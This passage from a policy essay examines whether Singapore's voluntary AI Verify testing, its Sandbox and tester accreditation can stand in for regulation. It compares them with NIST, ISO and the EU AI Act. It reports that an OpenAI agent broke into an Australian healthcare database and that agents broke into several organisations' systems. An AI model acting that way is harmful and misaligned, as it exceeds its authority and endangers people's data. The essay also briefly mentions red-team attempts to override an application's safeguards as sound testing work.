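Both older tables refer to versions of AI Verify from before the May 2025 update, and neither matches the current numbering. They use a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", which was separate from the eleven principles and is not in the 2025 framework. The tables match six of NIST's 19 categories partly to this heading, and three of the nine groups of ISO controls (AI policy, resources and the use of AI systems) only to it.

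IMDA seems to have moved at least some of this material into the section on accountability. The 2024 table matched ISO's controls on resources to item 12.1. Process 9.12.1 now covers an inventory of AI systems and their resources, with the same examples as ISO's list (data, tools, computing systems and people). Readers can find the new location only by comparing the texts.

Other references point to items that no longer exist. The 2023 table cites Reproducibility 3.13 for third-party software and data, but that section now ends at 3.12. Several outdated references are harder to notice because their numbers are still in use but now refer to something else. The 2024 table cites Safety 4.1.1 for ISO's controls on impact assessment. In the current framework, 4.1.1 is a test of generative AI for problems such as hallucination and toxic output, and it does not apply to a credit-scoring model. The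 assessment of effects on the people concerned is now at 4.2.1.

The mappings for suppliers have the same problem. The 2023 table points to Accountability 9.5, which now covers a company's internal roles. The ISO table points to 9.6.1 to 9.8.1, which now cover access rights, suppliers and audit trails, so only the part on suppliers fits.

NIST's list includes no newer mapping of AI Verify to the main framework. The 2025 table matches the current numbering but covers only the Generative AI Profile. The bank therefore has to use the 2023 table for its credit-scoring model and check every reference by hand.

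### Do the crosswalks save companies work?

The Foundation presents the first crosswalk as a way to cut the cost of meeting several sets of requirements, and the saving is plausible. If an American client asks how the bank vets the supplier of its chatbot's model, staff can use the 2025 table to find the file they assembled for process 9.7.1, then read the NIST actions to see what to add. But NIST expects unlabelled mappings to save only "a little time", because users still have to read and understand both documents.

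The other argument is that crosswalks give countries a shared vocabulary. The Future of Privacy Forum believes the first crosswalk showed that two governments could find a common language for frameworks that looked different, and that it could serve as a model for others. The 2025 framework supports this argument, since IMDA adopted some of NIST's wording. Process 8.3.1 covers output that reproduces "plagiarized, trademarked, patented, licensed content or trade secret material", and NIST's action MG-3.1-004 contains exactly the same list. A company that writes its policies for AI Verify will therefore use terms that an American auditor knows. Because of this borrowing, a close match in the 2025 table doesn't show that the two agencies reached the same view independently.

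It is less clear whether anyone relies on the tables. When the AI Verify Foundation announced the first crosswalk, it said companies could use AI Verify to achieve the outcomes of both frameworks. Neither that announcement nor the Future of Privacy Forum's explanation names a company, auditor or regulator that has relied on the crosswalk, or estimates how much work it saves. MDDI's later statement, *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the completed mapping as part of the two governments' work on AI, which is evidence of diplomatic interest, not of use. Better evidence would be an auditor accepting a bank's AI Verify file as proof of a NIST action, or a regulator excusing the bank from a second assessment. The crosswalks do not require anyone to do either, so an American client can accept the bank's report, ask for more or ignore it.

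## Can voluntary testing take the place of regulation?

Singapore has no general law on AI. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, defends that choice in detail in *Assurance as Infrastructure* (2026). Lim describes three layers: existing laws apply whatever the technology, Parliament adds narrow laws when a gap becomes urgent, and assurance lets companies show how they have tested and governed their systems. Regulators can then find out what works before they make anything compulsory. Lim argues that "demonstrable trust can do some of the work" of a comprehensive AI statute.

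How much of the work it can do depends on four premises:

1. Checks can capture good conduct.
2. The results are reliable.
3. Enough companies will test without a law that makes them.
4. Other laws protect the people whom AI harms.

### Can checks capture good conduct?

Most of AI Verify's process checks only confirm that a document exists, and its technical tests have no pass marks. More specific checks are possible, but they take a lot of work. The best evidence for this comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which IMDA and the Foundation paired 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 testing firms between February and May 2025. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare.

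*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, found that the risks depended heavily on how an application was used. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They usually needed test data specific to the use, and no deployer had the right data ready.

Resaro, one of the testing firms, examined an assistant that summarises cases for money-laundering investigators. Its paper *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* explains that the same language model could pass or fail a test for made-up content, depending on the prompts and the subject matter. A bank can therefore learn little about an application it has built on a model from the model's good score.

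Applications vary too much for either IMDA or lawmakers to list the right tests for each one, so a detailed AI statute would have the same problem as a universal checklist. Lawmakers could, however, require each company to set limits for its own system, justify them and publish them. The need for tailored checks is therefore a reason to avoid detailed rules, but not a reason to reject a legal duty to test.

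Voluntary testing also lets the company choose which risks to test for. The three that interested most deployers in the pilot were accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for their particular use, and content safety. Unfair treatment of the people affected was not among them, perhaps partly because 12 of the 17 applications served internal users. But a company that chooses its own tests has good reason to start with the failures that would harm it most, which may not be the ones that would do other people the most harm.

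In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), the policy researcher Manoj Harjani argues that debate about AI governance concentrates on unintended harm, such as bias, and neglects deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems. IMDA's Starter Kits partly address this gap, since they include attempts to override an application's safeguards. But even if all these attempts fail, a cleverer attack may still succeed.

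### Are the results reliable?

A company that tests itself can choose a measure that makes its system look good, and IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Self-testing may still be useful inside a company such as a bank, though that is no reason for its customers to believe the results. When AI Verify was new, Mark Tan, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit*, hoped that self-assessment would lead companies to improve their use of AI.

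Technology companies help steer the Foundation, which adds to the doubt because they have an interest in tests that their products pass. Microsoft, one of the Foundation's premier members, also formed a partnership with IMDA in June 2026 (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026). There is no sign that a member has weakened a test, and the companies know things about their systems that IMDA needs to learn.

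IMDA's answer to both worries is outside testing. The AI Verify Foundation set five rules for the pilot:

- The application had to use at least one large language model or a similar model that also handles other media, such as images.
- It had to be in use or intended for use, so experiments did not qualify.
- The work had to consist of technical tests, not process checks.
- The tests had to cover the application, not just the model underneath.
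- The tester had to be a different organisation from the builder and the deployer.

### A hospital's test

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, entered an application that reads colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up in line with American guidelines. The hospital hoped to eventually use it without a person checking every summary.

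The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a digital consulting company, tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports. Medical experts had worked out the correct facts and recommendation for each one. SoftServe compared the application's facts, and then its recommendations, with the experts'. It also wrote the guidelines as computer code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. The work took the two organisations about 30 hours.

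The application sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. This can happen when a patient meets several criteria that lead to the same advice, so missing one makes no difference. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors, which could change the recommendation for another patient. SoftServe also found that extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting them all at once, which gave the hospital a way to improve the design.

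The hospital benefited because the medical profession had already written down what a good recommendation is, though SoftServe's code still missed some unusual cases. Many deployers have no such standard to test against. A bank, for example, has none for how large a gap in refusal rates between two groups is acceptable.

The sample was also small. If the application had made the right recommendation in 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With 950 right out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to between 93% and 96%. The case study acknowledges that 100 documents can't capture the variety of real reports, and gives 1,000 as an example of the number a deployer might need. But busy experts have to label every additional report.

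The real scores are confidential. The hospital learned how accurate its application was and how to improve it, but patients and other hospitals thinking of buying something similar can learn only how SoftServe tested it.

Human experts were essential at every stage of the pilot, from designing tests to interpreting results. Many testers used a second language model to grade answers because human review alone would be too slow at scale, but people still had to check the grader. Shameek Kundu, the Foundation's director, told The Straits Times that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The reliability of a test result therefore depends on the people who produced it, and a buyer needs some way of judging them.

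The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants also wanted two testers to get the same result on the same system. Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX asked for standards that would make results from different tools comparable, and Miguel Fernandes of Resaro suggested formal accreditation. Singapore has since proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, it is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

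### The Sandbox and the accredited testers

IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). An application qualifies only if testing it would teach IMDA and the Foundation something new.

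The rules in IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) favour the deployer's privacy. Participants publish their methods, tools and difficulties, but only the deployer and the tester see the results, unless a participant asks to share them with IMDA or another regulator. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects. Taking part does not lead to a certificate or regulatory approval.

These terms make sense for a programme meant to develop testing methods, because companies are more willing to submit a flawed system for testing if the flaws stay private. They also allow a company to fail a test, keep using the system and tell nobody. The Sandbox can help regulators write good rules later, but in the meantime it does little to hold companies to account.

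The Foundation launched the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026 to help companies choose a tester. In an announcement republished by Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), the Foundation said companies had struggled to find capable testing firms because nobody had clearly defined what a qualified one was. According to AsiaOne, five firms gained accreditation at the launch: PwC Singapore, Resaro, AIDX Tech, Vulcan and Knovel Engineering.

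The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* checks a firm's technical claims against guidelines such as the Starter Kit for applications built on language models. The assessment also covers the firm's track record, finances, capacity and business scope, and firms are expected to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again.

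Accreditation covers the tester's competence within a stated scope and does not certify the systems it tests. The Foundation warns that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover:

- risks that emerge later
- differences between the tested setting and the one where the system is used
- problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' systems
- changes made after the test.

The company that hires the tester is still responsible for any remaining risk. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, added at the launch that an accredited firm isn't necessarily able to test every type of AI system, as AsiaOne reported. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so a bank could use the list of accredited firms to find a tester for its chatbot, but the list would be a poor guide for choosing one for its credit-scoring model.

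Accreditation makes it less likely that a company will hire an incompetent tester. It does much less to make the tester independent, since the company still chooses the tester, pays it and agrees what to test. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) distinguishes testers under contract to a company from independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. Singapore's programme accredits businesses that sell testing services. Resaro, one of the first five accredited, is also a premier member of the Foundation that accredited it. Even if the Foundation assessed Resaro fairly, an accreditor with no such tie would be easier to trust.

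Voluntary testing also risks "audit-washing", in which a weak or narrow audit makes a bad system look trustworthy. A company could truthfully advertise that an accredited firm had tested its product but not mention what the test left out. The Foundation's warnings help only if customers read them. Requiring companies to publish the scope and results of any test they advertise would help more.

### Do enough companies test?

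Neither IMDA nor the AI Verify Foundation appears to publish how many AI Verify tests have been completed or how many reports companies have released. In May 2025, the Foundation's *AI Verify users* page had seven user stories from six organisations. Four of the six (Dell, IBM, Resaro and Singapore Airlines) are members of the Foundation, and one of the stories is about contributing code to the toolkit. Other companies may have used the software privately, but private tests don't increase outsiders' trust.

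Roy Choudhury (2026) reports in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* that 30 applications from 14 sectors had undergone outside testing through the Sandbox since February 2025. The pilot began that month, so the total probably includes the pilot's 17 applications. That would leave about 13 for the Sandbox's first ten months, which is respectable for a research programme but very few for a programme meant to take the place of regulation.

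The companies that volunteer may also be mostly careful ones with good results to show, since careless companies have a strong reason to stay away. Even if thousands of companies used AI Verify, the riskiest systems could be missing.

Lim argues that voluntary frameworks can become requirements in practice. Government agencies and companies may refuse to buy untested systems, and insurers may ask for evidence before they offer cover. This could work well between organisations. Changi General Hospital, for instance, could refuse to sign a contract until a supplier produced a test report. But a person applying for a loan has no such power, and often won't know that the bank uses a model.

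In 2023 an MP asked how the government would get companies that depend on AI, such as platform companies, to join the Foundation. MCI (2023), the ministry then responsible, replied that AI Verify was voluntary and suggested that unions could use it as a basis for talking to employers about AI. A union could press an employer to run the tests, but it couldn't force the employer to run them or to publish the report.

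### Which laws already protect people?

The laws that already apply to AI in Singapore mostly deal with a particular harm or industry:

- **Personal data.** The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 is the main law, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.
- **Medical devices and vehicles.** Companies must register medical devices that contain AI before anyone uses them, under the Health Products Act, and the Road Traffic Act allows for the testing and use of self-driving vehicles. JD Supra's *AI Watch* lists both.
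- **Employment.** Employers that use AI will have to follow the fair-hiring rules of the Workplace Fairness Act, which MDDI (2026) described in July as upcoming.
- **Scams and elections.** Police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt scams that use AI, and a 2024 law bans deceptive digital depictions of candidates in election advertising.
- **Other harm.** Courts can apply the ordinary law of contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), as MDDI told Parliament in another answer.

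The state does enforce its laws. Lim notes that the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine financial institutions in July 2025, and that Parliament passed the election law in about five weeks. Neither involved a company's failure to test an AI system, but both make the threat of intervention credible.

Someone refused credit by a biased model has much less protection. None of the statutes that MDDI cited in July deals specifically with unfair lending. For financial services, it pointed to AI risk guidelines from MAS, and said that such sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset". MAS has since issued its guidelines, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Elysia Tan, 2026). The applicant can complain to MAS or perhaps sue. But first she would have to suspect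 that a model had treated her unfairly, and the best evidence might be in a test report that the bank has no general duty to produce or show her.

Lim acknowledges that the system acts fastest on the harms that citizens see most easily, such as scams and fake videos of candidates. Bias in a model is hard to see because each applicant knows only her own result. Testing would reveal the pattern, so legal protection is weakest where compulsory testing would help most.

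He also points out that a cyberattack from abroad may involve no deployer in Singapore whom a regulator could hold responsible. This concern became more pressing in autumn 2026, when, Tan reports, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database. Singapore's agencies had received no report of such an attack by an unsupervised agent. A domestic duty to test wouldn't prevent an attack from abroad, so this gap supports better cyber defence and international rules more than a general AI law.

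### How the EU compares

The EU's AI Act requires assessment of "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. For most of these uses, the system's provider carries out the assessment itself, much as a company does with AI Verify. Unlike with AI Verify, the law sets the requirements, authorities can demand the documents, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

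These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In April the EU's institutions were negotiating a delay to 2 December 2027, according to Agent Liability's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* (2026), a page that tracks the Act. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were late. This supports IMDA's view that rules need tests and standards behind them. But the EU planned to postpone its requirements, not to make them voluntary, and a deadline gives companies a stronger reason to start testing.

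### What ministers now say about a general law

At Davos in January 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong described Singapore's approach as a "very light touch in terms of regulation". Harjani, who quotes the remark, doubted that Singapore could stay so relaxed. MPs have since repeatedly asked when voluntary guidance would become binding.

When asked in February 2026 about compulsory content filters and audits, MDDI said that testing standards were still developing. That is a fair reason not to write detailed tests into law, but also not to rely too heavily on voluntary tests. In May the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for AI agents in high-risk sectors. MDDI promised to monitor how those sectors used agents and to adjust its guidance, but named no trigger.

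In its July answer, MDDI listed three factors: how a company uses the technology, what harm could result, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It set no thresholds for them and did not commit to compulsory human oversight of automated decisions. When MPs asked in August about binding rules for high-consequence agents, and in September about binding rules for sensitive uses of chatbots, MDDI referred them to the July answer both times.

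In the autumn, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems, the government put more emphasis on strengthening safeguards. On 6 October CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that it was considering further measures. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that existing rules already applied to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. In November his colleague Jasmin Lau said that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). None of these statements announced a general AI law.

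Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, had gone further in September by comparing AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote in a post reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026). Teo counted AI Verify among Singapore's efforts so far. Unlike an airline facing a safety inspection, though, a company can decline to use AI Verify or keep a failed test from regulators.
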